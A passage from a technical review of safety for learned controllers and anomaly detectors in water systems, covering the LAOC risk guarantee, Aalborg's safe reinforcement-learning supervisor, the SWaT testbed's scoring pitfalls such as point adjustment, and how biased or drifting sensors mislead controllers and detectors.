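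LAOC therefore keeps part of the allowance in reserve. Alongside the real tank it simulates an imaginary one run by the prior, with the same customers. It accepts an action only if

*R*ₕ + *q*ₕ · (*x*ₕ₊₁ − *x*ₕ₊₁†)² ≤ (1 + λ) · *R*ₕ†

where *x*ₕ₊₁ and *x*ₕ₊₁† are the next levels in the real and imaginary tanks. Demand draws the same amount from both, so their difference can be calculated without a forecast. If the real tank is 5 m³ lower and both controllers then pump equally, it will stay 5 m³ lower for the rest of the day, adding risk every hour. The factor *q*ₕ is accordingly larger when more hours remain. Yang and colleagues prove that this reserve always leaves at least one acceptable action, namely whatever the prior would do in its imaginary tank. When the learned command fails the check, LAOC takes the nearest command that passes, or blends the learned command with the prior's until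 it passes.

The proof needs no assumption about the quality of the learned policy, but it needs several others. A small change in level or pumping must cause only a proportionately small change in the next level. The risk function must never be negative, must curve upwards everywhere (strong convexity), and must have no jumps or corners (smoothness). The period must have a known length, which is 24 hours in the experiments, and λ must be greater than zero. The real and imaginary tanks must start at the same level. LAOC also needs the true level, the risk function, the equation linking pump commands to water delivered, and the demand in the hour just past. The pump must carry out LAOC's command.

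### One tank with an upper and a lower level

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee does not ensure that the water stays between a minimum and a maximum level. Suppose an 80 m³ tank has a preferred volume of 40 m³ and must always hold between 15 m³ and 70 m³. To simplify the arithmetic, this example sets the first weight to 1 and ignores pumping power.

Suppose the prior holds the tank at 30 m³ all day, 10 m³ below the preferred level. It accumulates 100 units of risk an hour, or 2,400 in 24 hours. The learned controller holds 32 m³ for 23 hours, accumulating 64 units an hour, then leaves the pump off while customers draw 20 m³. The level falls to 12 m³, and the last hour adds 28², or 784, bringing the day's total to 2,256. By this measure the learned controller was safer than the prior, yet it broke a lower limit that the prior never came near. The measure can also permit a breach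 of the upper limit, since 23 hours at 48 m³ and one at 72 m³ total 2,496, well within the 3,360 that λ = 0.4 allows.

In practice LAOC would be more cautious than this, because its reserve penalises distance from the prior's tank. But the reserve protects the same running total, and neither 15 nor 70 appears in the calculation. The inequality guarantees only that the level in any one hour is within √3,360, or about 58 m³, of the preferred volume. The tank has only 40 m³ on either side of that volume, so the inequality doesn't rule out any level the tank can hold.

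Putting the limits into the risk function doesn't solve the problem. A penalty that jumps at 15 m³ breaks the smoothness assumption. Yang and colleagues do allow a steeper penalty for low levels than for high ones, which makes a shortage count for more, but low risk in quiet hours can still offset a dangerous hour. A utility would also need ordinary high-level and low-level cut-outs. Once a cut-out overrides the pump, the command carried out is not the one LAOC chose, so the proof no longer applies.

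The guarantee is also relative to the prior, so if the prior manages the tank poorly, LAOC may manage it 40% worse still. A riskier prior gives the learned policy more freedom, since the allowance is a multiple of the prior's risk. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report that LAOC cost more to run when they paired it with their least risky prior. An operator who judged the system by its savings would therefore have a reason to choose a riskier prior.

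### LAOC in simulation

Yang and colleagues tested LAOC on simulated buildings 75 m high, each with 80 m³ of rooftop tanks. They multiplied the hourly water use of university residence halls by ten to represent demand in a tall, crowded building. They trained a small neural network on four halls and tested it on year-long records for 20 buildings, generated from two other halls. They used California electricity prices and carbon intensity from 2022 for training and from 2023 for testing. The prior was a simple method that adjusts pumping step by step to reduce risk, without a forecast.

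| Controller | Average energy cost (US$) | Average carbon (kg) | Highest risk ratio | Highest risk ratio with altered demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 7,344 | 17,994 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned policy alone | 6,169 | 16,123 | 6.17 | 11.00 |
| LAOC, λ = 0.4 | 6,872 | 17,037 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| LAOC, λ = 0.8 | 6,690 | 16,526 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Predictive control with a learned forecast | 7,008 | 18,007 | 6.19 | 41.2 |

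On ordinary demand, the learned policy alone cut the energy bill by 16% compared with the prior, and LAOC cut it by 6% or 9%, depending on λ. Safety therefore reduced the possible saving by roughly half or more. On one simulated day, the tank fell to 10 m³ under the learned policy alone but stayed fairly close to the preferred 40 m³ under LAOC with λ = 0.8.

The paper's reported risk ratios don't match its definition of the ratio, which is a controller's risk divided by the prior's. The prior should therefore score exactly 1, but it scores 2.04. The researchers evidently divided by something else, perhaps the risk of an ideal controller that knows the whole day in advance. LAOC's scores fit that reading, under which the guarantee would limit them to (1 + λ) times the prior's score. With λ = 0.4 the limit would be 2.86, and LAOC scored 2.76. With λ = 0.8 it would be 3.67, and LAOC scored 3.40.

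LAOC satisfied its inequality in every test. This is a useful check on the software but adds little evidence about a real building, because the simulation satisfied the proof's assumptions by construction. The altered demand in the last column includes random noise in every hour, with a standard deviation of 30% of the maximum demand. This noise partly cancels out over a day, whereas a burst pipe or a fire raises demand for hours, which is a harder test for a tank.

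Predictive control did badly in the table because its learned forecast had an average error of 5%. When the researchers substituted an artificial forecast with a 3% error, the highest risk ratio fell from 6.19 to 2.52 and the energy cost fell to $6,924. That is less risk than LAOC with λ = 0.4, for only $52 more. On ordinary days, better forecasting could therefore help about as much as a learned policy with a guarantee. LAOC's advantage is that its limit on risk doesn't depend on the forecast.

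### Aalborg University's supervisor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Jorge Val Ledesma and two colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design from Aalborg University in Denmark that deals with tank levels directly. Ledesma's 2022 doctoral thesis, which has the same title, develops it further. The controller was meant to learn while running a water network, so that small utilities would not have to pay for a detailed model. In the group's earlier tests, which had no supervisor, the tank level repeatedly crossed its limits while the controller was learning.

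At each step, the supervisor takes the learned command and predicts the next tank level with a deliberately crude linear model, which needs little more than the rough size of the tank and the average demand. If the prediction lies between the limits, the command goes to the pump. If not, the supervisor solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise *Q̂*(*x*ₖ, *u*), subject to *h*low ≤ *ĥ*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *h*high and *u*low ≤ *u* ≤ *u*high

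Here *Q̂* is the learned controller's estimate of long-run cost and *ĥ*ₖ₊₁ is the predicted level. The replacement is thus the command with the lowest estimated cost among those that the crude model predicts will be safe. Unlike LAOC, this supervisor has explicit upper and lower limits on the level, but there is no proof that the real level will stay between them.

The design worked in simulation, but the level reached the lower limit after about seven days and hovered there until around day 16, while the supervisor intervened repeatedly. By then the controller had learned a good policy and held the level at its target. In the laboratory, on a small-scale network of real pumps, pipes and tanks, the level crossed the safety limit despite the supervisor. According to Ledesma, this happened because the linear model did not represent the laboratory system accurately.

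The thesis therefore presents a second version, which corrects the crude model using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates both the next level and the uncertainty of that estimate. The supervisor accepts a command only if the predicted level stays within limits with a margin for that uncertainty. In a 15-hour laboratory run, the margin was wide for the first three hours, so the supervisor intervened often. The level was settling towards its target by about hour six and stayed within its limits from then on.

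This version has two weaknesses. If the margin is wider than half the distance between the limits, no command can satisfy it, so the method sets the margin to zero and relies on the prediction alone. The supervisor can therefore lose its margin just when its model is least certain. The method also adds variation to commands after the check, including the supervisor's own replacements, because the learner needs varied data, so the command that reaches the pump is not exactly the one the supervisor approved.

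### Learning to predict at a real drinking-water plant

Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to make predictions about a real drinking-water plant in Canada, but did not control it. They had no realistic simulator of the plant and no money to commission one, so they started with prediction, the part of reinforcement learning that carries no risk.

The plant reported 480 sensor values every second. For a chosen reading *o*, such as the pressure on a filter membrane, the model predicted a weighted sum of future values:

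*G*ₜ = *o*ₜ₊₁ + γ · *o*ₜ₊₂ + γ² · *o*ₜ₊₃ + …

With γ below 1, readings in the near future count most. This quantity starts to rise before the reading does, and it is smoother than a forecast for a single moment. The model can also learn at every step, by comparing its last prediction with the new reading plus γ times its new prediction and correcting itself by a fraction of the difference.

A fixed model struggles because the data keep changing. Readings shifted when staff cleaned the sensors, and backwashing the filters changed even the range of valid readings. Spring snowmelt changed the river, and some days looked nothing like others in the same week. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the model on four days of records and replayed the fifth day as if it were live. In a harder test, they trained it on all of November and replayed the first week of December. The weighted sums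 were easier to predict accurately than single future values, and a model that kept learning during the replay did better than one that stopped after training.

Replaying a record is a poor test of control, because the record can't show what would have happened under a different dose. It is still a fair way to test predictions, which don't change the water. Delays in the plant add to the problem with testing control, since a new dose affects filter pressure within 30 minutes but filter damage from overdosing may take months to appear.

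Continued learning also makes assurance harder, because a model that updates itself every few seconds is no longer the model that engineers tested last month. Engineers can at least examine a supervisor that does not learn, since it stays fixed.

### Yokogawa's distillation column and Google's data centres

Outside the water industry, learned controllers were already running equipment by then. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller operate valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days in a row. The column reused waste heat, which made it hard to control, and experienced staff had been adjusting the valves by hand. The controller, which Yokogawa had first trained on a simulator, had to keep product quality and liquid levels within bounds through changing winter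 weather. In 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently after about a year of use, and Yokogawa reported 40% lower steam consumption than under manual control.

A 35-day run shows that the method can work, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at random, 35 days without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 12 days. A full year without failure would rule out rates above about three a year. The year of use was valuable mainly because it covered every season.

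From 2016, Google's learned cooling system recommended settings to data-centre staff, and in 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most energy within the safety constraints. Energy savings rose from about 12% at first to around 30% after nine months.

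Google also published the system's safeguards. The system discarded actions whose estimated uncertainty was too high and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked them again against its own limits before acting. If the learned controller broke a constraint or lost its connection, conventional rules took over gradually to avoid sudden changes. Staff could also switch the learned controller off at any time. The local check is more valuable because it runs on separate equipment at the site and doesn't rely on the cloud software being right, although both may use the same sensors.

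Later work on cooling buildings was also cautious about learning. Janjua and colleagues describe a controller that updated once a day. Its designers avoided training it on operators' records because the records covered too few different actions.

### Learned control in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa has since moved to larger plants. In late 2025 it announced that several of its learned controllers were running together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they help remove acidic gases from natural gas. It reported that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

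In drinking water, the clearest example is Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 in Alberta. Amii's *Martha White on AI-Powered Water Systems* (2024) reports that RL Core Technologies, a company co-founded by Martha White and Adam White, has applied reinforcement learning at the town's plant. Both worked on the 2023 prediction study and are fellows at Amii, an Alberta research institute. The work began on a small-scale plant inside the full-size one, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). A pilot plant like this allows experiments on real river water and is a sensible middle step between a simulator and the public supply.

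RL Core's software now continually adjusts chemical doses and how often the filters are washed, according to The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* says the software could cut chemical use by 13% and the water wasted in washing filters by 15%. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia use the technology. Alberta Enterprise's *Optimizing Efficiency In Water and Wastewater Management* (2025) says it is also reducing odours at Edmonton's wastewater plant.

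Most of these accounts come from organisations that promote or support the company, and the accounts measure efficiency. As with K-water's coagulant, lower chemical use may come from less waste or from a smaller safety margin.

### What a supervisor depends on

A supervisor can prevent only the problems its limits cover. If it limits only the water level, it would allow a tank to stay nearly full of the same ageing water for a week. Ledesma's second version therefore added a minimum daily turnover, the share of the tank's water replaced each day. The supervisor had to estimate turnover, and in the laboratory its estimate differed noticeably from the true value. Ledesma considered the difference minor because the estimate represented a worst case. Limits also go out of date. For example, a minimum level that suits winter demand may leave too little water to fight a fire in summer.

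LAOC depends on the plant model as much as the Aalborg design does, although LAOC's guarantee sounds unconditional. If a worn pump delivers 17 m³ when the equation assumes 20, LAOC miscalculates both the real tank's next level and the level of the imaginary tank it uses as a benchmark. The real tank may then violate the inequality even though LAOC's calculations satisfy it.

Both designs also rely on the level gauge being accurate. If it sticks at 40 m³ while the tank drains, the supervisor will allow commands that empty the tank, so the pump still needs a separate float switch.

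Even with correct limits, a good model and an accurate gauge, the supervisor has to act while the equipment can still keep the system within those limits. Ledesma points out that a system can be inside its limits when every available command will take it outside them. The Aalborg supervisor checks one step ahead, and its design assumes that the pump is always strong enough to prevent a violation in that time.

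This assumption can fail during a fire. Suppose the lower limit is 15 m³, the pump delivers at most 20 m³ an hour, and firefighters and residents together draw 30 m³ an hour. If the tank holds 24 m³ when the fire starts, it will hold 14 m³ an hour later even with the pump at full speed. The tank would have to start with 35 m³ to stay within the limit through a two-hour fire. The supervisor would therefore have to refuse commands that take the level below 35 m³ even on days without a fire, which would remove much of the storage that the learned controller uses to save money.

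## Anomaly detection on the SWaT water treatment testbed

An anomaly detector compares plant data with a learned pattern of normal operation, whereas a supervisor checks commands against limits that engineers wrote in advance. To test a detector, researchers need plant records that mark exactly when things went wrong. Utilities rarely have such records, so many studies use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

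### The plant and its dataset

SWaT produces 5 US gallons (19 litres) of filtered water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its six stages. The plant stores raw water in a tank, checks its quality and doses it with chemicals, and pushes it through ultrafiltration membranes. Ultraviolet lamps then destroy any remaining chlorine, reverse osmosis removes dissolved impurities, and a final tank holds the treated water. Each stage has its own PLC, and a historian stores the data.

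The researchers ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second, which gave 946,722 samples. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and over the other four the researchers staged 36 attacks, which they sorted by how many points and stages each one affected. Twenty-six affected a single point in one stage, four affected several points in one stage, two affected single points in more than one stage, and four affected several points across stages. The effects could outlast the attack. After one 12-minute attack, the level data for the raw-water tank took nearly two hours to settle.

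Goh and colleagues logged the start and end of every attack, so they could label each second as normal or not. They argue that a real industrial site could not supply accurate labels, because its owners can only assume when a fault or attack took place. That is a good reason to build a testbed. But the seven days of normal operation include no change of season, and the tanks were filling from empty for the first five or six hours. The abnormal periods are all deliberate attacks, so the dataset is little help in judging how a detector would perform with a fouled analyser or a worn pump.

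Sources disagree on the number of attacks. iTrust, which owns the testbed, lists 41 on its dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 continuous stretches of attack in the labels. One of these stretches lasts ten hours, whereas Goh and colleagues report that attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour.

### How a detector works

Most detectors first estimate what the sensors should read. Some predict the next readings from the last few. Others compress all 51 signals into a smaller set of numbers and rebuild the signals from those. A model fitted only to normal data learns, for example, that a tank's level rises when its inlet valve is open and its pump is off. It should then estimate normal readings well and abnormal ones badly.

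The detector turns its errors into a score. A common choice is

*s*ₜ = max over *i* of |*x*ₜ,ᵢ − *x̂*ₜ,ᵢ| / σᵢ

where *x*ₜ,ᵢ is the reading of sensor *i* at time *t*, *x̂*ₜ,ᵢ is the estimate and σᵢ is the usual size of the error for that sensor. If the model expects a level of 500 mm, the gauge reads 520 mm and errors are usually about 4 mm, that sensor contributes a score of 5. The detector raises an alarm when *s*ₜ exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold from normal data alone, for instance at a value that only 1% of the training scores exceed. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and misses more events.

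### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged moments that really belong to an attack. Recall is the share of attack moments that the detector flags. With *TP* for correctly flagged moments, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for missed attack moments,

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a record contains 100 minutes of attack and a detector flags 80 minutes, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't score high by doing well on only one.

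Accuracy is misleading here because most of any record is normal operation. Attacks take up 12.2% of the SWaT test record used in *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. A detector that flagged every moment would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.122 and an F1 of 0.217, so a useful detector needs a much higher F1.

### Point adjustment

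For years, researchers commonly applied point adjustment before scoring a detector. This alters the detector's output so that flagging even one moment of an attack counts as detecting the whole attack. The idea is sensible, since an operator needs only one alarm to start looking. But the adjustment still counts false alarms moment by moment. At one reading a second, a single lucky flag in a ten-minute attack counts as 600 correct readings, while a false flag counts as one error.

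A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, chance of missing all 600 readings of a ten-minute attack, so its adjusted recall is close to 1. It also flags 1% of the normal readings, which is 0.9% of the whole record, while the flags credited as correct cover 12.2%. Its adjusted precision is therefore about 0.93 and its F1 about 0.96, even though its flags don't depend on what is happening in the plant.

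Experimental results match this arithmetic. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), random scores on SWaT reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Sarfraz and colleagues got 0.963 and 0.218, and their random scores beat every real method they tried on the adjusted measure. Without adjustment, a detector that flagged every point would get about the same F1 as the random scores.

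Some papers still report the adjusted measure alongside the plain one. The table combines 2024 results from Sarfraz and colleagues with results from *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (November 2026).

| Year | Method | Plain F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Random scores | 0.218 | 0.963 |
| 2024 | Principal component analysis | 0.833 | 0.895 |
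| 2024 | GDN, a graph neural network | 0.810 | 0.866 |
| 2024 | Anomaly Transformer | 0.765 | 0.941 |
| 2026 | Nearest neighbours | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| 2026 | TSMixer | 0.784 | 0.945 |
| 2026 | MtsCID | 0.014 | 0.842 |
| 2026 | STAGER | 0.873 | 0.943 |

MtsCID flagged less than 1% of the attack time, yet the adjustment raised its score from 0.014 to 0.842. In the 2026 comparison of ten detectors, TSMixer ranked first on the adjusted score, but its unadjusted score was level with that of nearest neighbours, a decades-old method that looks up the most similar past readings.

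### Results under stricter scoring

Without the adjustment, complex models lose most of their apparent advantage. Principal component analysis, which rebuilds the signals from a fixed set of weighted sums, had the best plain F1 of any method that Sarfraz and colleagues tried on SWaT. They also trained simple linear models to copy several of the deep ones, and the copies detected attacks almost as well. For example, GDN scored 0.810 and its linear copy scored 0.808. STAGER scored 0.873, which is higher than all of these but only nine points above a lookup of past readings.

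The plain F1 also has a weakness on SWaT, because it weights each attack by its length. The test record that Sarfraz and colleagues used has 44,991 time steps, apparently ten seconds apart, or about 125 hours, 15 of them under attack. The ten-hour attack would then account for roughly two thirds of the attack time. A detector that found that attack in full, missed every other one and raised no false alarms would score about 0.79. Four of the ten detectors in the 2026 comparison had a recall of about 65% and a precision of about 98%, as would be expected if they had found little besides the ten-hour attack.

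Scores also depend heavily on how researchers choose the threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual protocol of using the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, which no utility could do in advance. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports F1 scores on SWaT of only 0.348 for principal component analysis and 0.416 for a convolutional neural network. Random scores get 0.079, the F1 expected from flagging at random about 6% of the time, so that study evidently did not use the threshold that maximized each method's F1. Differences in data preparation may also explain some of the gap between the two studies.

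Affiliation-F1, one of the measures that replaced point adjustment, also needs care. It gives credit for alarms that are close in time to an event. On SWaT, random anomaly scores got an affiliation-F1 of 0.69 and the convolutional network got 0.12, the reverse of their order on plain F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the newer measures on 250 data series from outside the water industry. On affiliation-F1, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, that rose to 98%. Measures built on precision and recall were much harder to match by chance, at 14% or less. If a paper reports only its best run and not the number of runs, its result may therefore be due to luck.

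Average scores across many datasets are low. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) compares its own method with 24 earlier ones on 19 datasets, using a measure that covers all thresholds and gives a perfect detector a score of 1. Principal component analysis was again the best of the earlier methods, averaging 0.329, while the new method reached 0.463.

### When normal operation changes

A utility has to set its detection threshold before it knows what will happen. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWaT by converting the errors of five detectors to a common score and setting each threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On the test data, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal operating time as anomalous. The fifth, GeCo, which derives its rules automatically from normal operation, flagged 1.3%.

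Three of the four detectors could still partly distinguish attacks from normal operation. GDN had an 81% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. But an alarm that sounds for most of the day is useless, even if it's based on scores that are usually higher during attacks.

Updating a detector's model of normal behavior with recent data can improve or worsen detection. It raised that chance from 85% to 92% for FuSAGNet but cut it from 89% to 52% for GeCo, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A long attack can enter the recent data, after which the detector treats it as normal. A slow fault could have the same effect at a working plant.

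Chemical analysers drifted most. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* excluded them from training because their baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between records. That may be reasonable for a study of attacks on pumps and tanks, but a drinking-water plant relies on chemical analysers for much of its evidence that the water is safe. A detector that doesn't use them can't be the main defence against incorrect chemical dosing.

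Sarfraz and colleagues call SWaT flawed and want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark. It is a poor basis for claiming that one method is two points better than another. It is more useful for testing whether a detector keeps working as data drift, which also happens in real plants. A detector that fails after a week on SWaT is unlikely to last a year anywhere else.

### False alarms over a year

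SWaT also has far more attacks than a utility should expect. As in the earlier example, a detector that checks once a minute with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises about 526 false alarms a year. If one real event occurs that year and the detector catches it, about one alarm in 527 is real.

This counts every flagged minute as a separate alarm, which is reasonable only if the checks are independent, meaning that a false alarm at 10:00 doesn't make another at 10:01 more likely. Staff would then face about ten unconnected false alarms a week. In practice, each minute's readings resemble the previous minute's, and cleaning a sensor might keep a detector in alarm for half an hour. If false alarms come in runs averaging 25 minutes and the software groups each run into one alarm, the 526 false-alarm minutes become 21 false alarms, and one alarm in 22 is true. If the checks were independent, grouping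 would barely reduce the number of alarms, because flagged minutes would rarely be consecutive.

Assuming independence can also make a remedy look much more effective than it is. For example, requiring two flagged minutes in a row before the alarm sounds would cut false alarms to about one every two years if checks were independent (525,600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.5 per year), but would remove hardly any if false flags come in runs of 25 minutes.

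*Sherlock* (2025), a dataset for detecting intrusions in power grids, includes a scoring scheme that suits this problem. The scheme treats a continuous signal as one alarm, and its metrics are the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. An alarm that starts before an attack counts as false, even if it is still sounding when the attack begins. This is strict but fair, because an operator who has already dismissed an alarm learns nothing when it keeps sounding.

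A detector that is precise on SWaT can be imprecise at a plant where attacks are much rarer. STAGER's precision of 98% and recall of 79% on SWaT imply that it wrongly flags about 0.2% of normal time. If the same rates held at a plant with one hour-long event a year, the detector would correctly flag about 47 minutes of the event and wrongly flag about 1,000 minutes of normal operation, for a precision of 4%. SWaT's test record also has fewer than five days without an attack, which is too short to show whether a detector gives one false alarm a week or one a month.

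### Tests on utilities and other working plants

*Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested five detection products on utilities' own water-quality data, to which it added simulated contamination. Developers volunteered the products, which included CANARY, a tool EPA had helped to develop with Sandia National Laboratories. The agency did not set out to pick a winner. It reported detected events and invalid alerts separately, and examined what each product could have achieved with a different alert threshold and how detection varied with the contaminant.

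This design gives better evidence about false alarms than SWaT does, because the background data contain the ordinary disturbances of a real network. Its evidence about detection depends on how realistic the simulated contamination is. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluated the water-quality monitoring in Cincinnati's contamination warning pilot. Staff in a live deployment like this can count the alarms they had to investigate, but if nobody contaminates the water, they can't learn how many contaminations the system would miss.

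Utilities can raise the share of alarms that reflect real events by looking for more than contamination. One research team ran detection software on a year of water-quality data from a distribution network and compared the results with the utility's records. Known causes accounted for 86% of the clusters of detections. That share is far higher than one alarm in 527, largely because the team counted many kinds of water-quality event, which gave the software many more real events to find. The software still missed about a quarter of the clusters of customer complaints about water quality.

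Detection results from one setting carry over badly to another. Habib and colleagues found that studies of water networks rarely test a detector on more than one kind of dataset. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors outside the water industry, on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the classical statistical detectors caught every case of six of the seven simulated disturbances at moderate severity. On the real data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. Detectors that did well on the simulator still tended to do well on the real plant, so engineers can use a simulator to help choose a detector but not to predict how often it will catch a real event. An intruder who knows about a detector may also be able to evade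 it, which would lower the detection rate further.

### What an alarm can contribute to safety

A detector can flag combinations of readings that no single limit covers. If a tank's level holds steady while its meters show more water entering than leaving, each reading may be within its limits, but the readings are inconsistent with each other. An early alarm gives staff time to take a sample, check an instrument or switch to manual control. They still have to work out whether the process has changed or a sensor has failed.

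Some responses can be automated because a false alarm would do little harm. In one project that monitored watersheds for illicit discharges, CANARY found more than 90% of the events that people had identified by hand, and its alarms triggered an automatic sampler, so a false alarm wasted a bottle and a laboratory test. Few utilities would connect a detector with hundreds of false alarms a year to the outlet valve of a waterworks, because a mistaken shutdown could leave a town without water.

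An alarm alone is not a protection layer, because someone still has to notice it, believe it, find the cause and act in time. An F1 score doesn't measure how long detection or response takes. Suppose a plant treats 500 cubic metres an hour and holds the water in its contact tank for 30 minutes, and the dosing pump starts to overdose chlorine at the inlet. The detector flags the change after 10 minutes, an operator spends 20 minutes confirming it with a hand-held test, and closing the outlet takes another 10. By then, about 83 cubic metres of overdosed water have left the tank.

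The detector may not be independent of the equipment it monitors. On SWaT, detectors use historian records from the same sensors that the PLCs use. A chlorine analyser that reads low can therefore mislead both the detector and the control loop, whereas a trip with its own analyser would still act. Before crediting a detector with preventing an overdose, a utility would have to count the operator's response as part of the safeguard and show, for example through unannounced night-shift drills, that the outlet closes in time.

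## Sensor faults and the potable reuse fault-detection project

Instruments at a water plant get dirty, age and fall out of calibration, which introduces errors into any software that uses their readings. The National Alliance for Water Innovation (NAWI, 2022), a research programme funded by the US Department of Energy, calls faulty equipment and sensors "the most sensitive component to any automation strategy" in water systems. Some faults are obvious on an operator's screen, but the worst ones for a learned controller produce readings that look normal.

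### How instruments fail

| Fault | How the reading behaves | A common cause in water instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It is wrong by a constant amount | Staff calibrated the instrument against a bad standard |
| Slow drift | The error grows over days or weeks | Biofilm, a layer of microbes, builds up on a lens or electrode |
| Frozen reading | The same value repeats | A communication fault leaves the last value in the PLC |
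| Spikes | It jumps briefly and returns | Air bubbles cross the light beam of a turbidity meter |
| Lost signal | No valid value arrives | A cable breaks or the power fails |

A lost signal is the easiest fault to handle, provided the software recognises it. Many instruments send a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 means a reading of zero, so a PLC can distinguish a broken cable (no current) from water with no chlorine in it. Software that records the missing value as zero chlorine will drive the dosing pump to its maximum. Bias and drift are much harder to catch, because each reading is plausible on its own.

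### A chlorine analyser that reads 0.3 mg/L low

Suppose a chlorine analyser at the outlet of a contact tank reads 0.3 mg/L low. As with the dirty analyser described earlier, the control loop masks the error, raising the dose until the analyser reads 1.0 mg/L when the water contains 1.3 mg/L. An alarm on the chlorine reading does not go off, because the loop has removed the deviation that would trigger it.

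The only clue to the fault is the pump's output. At the plant in the earlier example, the correct dose was 1.8 mg/L, or 900 grams an hour, and the loop is now feeding 2.1 mg/L, or 1,050 grams an hour. But the pump would also deliver 1,050 grams an hour if the analyser were accurate and dirtier river water were using up 1.1 mg/L of chlorine instead of 0.8. Flow, pump speed and the chlorine reading would be the same in both cases, so only a separate test of the water can distinguish them.

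An analyser that reads 0.3 mg/L high is more dangerous. The loop then holds the true concentration at 0.7 mg/L, so 30 minutes of contact gives 21 mg·min/L of disinfection while the plant records 30 mg·min/L.

A model trained on these records learns the error as a property of the river. From a month in which the analyser read 0.3 mg/L low, it learns that this water needs a dose of 2.1 mg/L. The model may score almost perfectly when tested on other records from the same month, because they contain the same error. After staff clean the analyser, the model still outputs a dose of 2.1 mg/L. An anomaly detector trained on that month could even raise its first alarm when the reading becomes correct. Longer records reduce the error but don't remove it. If the analyser's error grows steadily from zero to 0.3 mg/L between monthly cleanings, the model learns an average overdose of about 0.15 mg/L.

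Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since the reward also depends on instrument readings. If the sensor reads 0.3 mg/L too low, a controller rewarded for holding measured chlorine at 1.0 mg/L would receive the full reward for holding the true value at 1.3 mg/L.

Wastewater plants have a similar problem with air. Their blowers supply oxygen to bacteria that break down waste, and the air needed is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the oxygen the water can hold and the oxygen it contains. With a saturation level of 9 mg/L and a setpoint of 2 mg/L, that gap is 7 mg/L. If the oxygen probe reads 0.5 mg/L low, the control loop keeps the water at 2.5 mg/L, the gap shrinks to 6.5 mg/L, and the blowers must supply about 8% more air to deliver the same amount of oxygen. A probe that reads high saves electricity but may leave the bacteria short of oxygen, so that ammonia passes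 through. Some plants also adjust the oxygen setpoint using an ammonium probe. If that probe reads 1 mg/L low, the controller will leave 1 mg/L more ammonium in the water than the operators intended.

### Checks, spare instruments and fallback

Staff correct bias and drift by calibrating the instrument, which means comparing it with a known standard or a hand-held test and adjusting for the difference. The error can grow again before the next visit, and any error in the standard or test carries over to the instrument. For example, expired reagents in a hand-held kit will put the same bias into every analyser that staff adjust with it.

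Software can check every reading for values outside the possible range, changes faster than the process allows, and values that never change. These checks catch lost signals, most spikes and many frozen readings, but they are nearly useless against slow drift. A chlorine sensor error that takes 30 days to reach 0.3 mg/L grows by 0.01 mg/L a day, far less than the chlorine level varies in normal operation.

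If a reading is important enough, a plant can install three instruments and use the median. If they read 1.01, 0.99 and 0.70 mg/L, the controller uses 0.99, and the low reading has no influence. The average would have been 0.90. With only two instruments, the plant can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is wrong.

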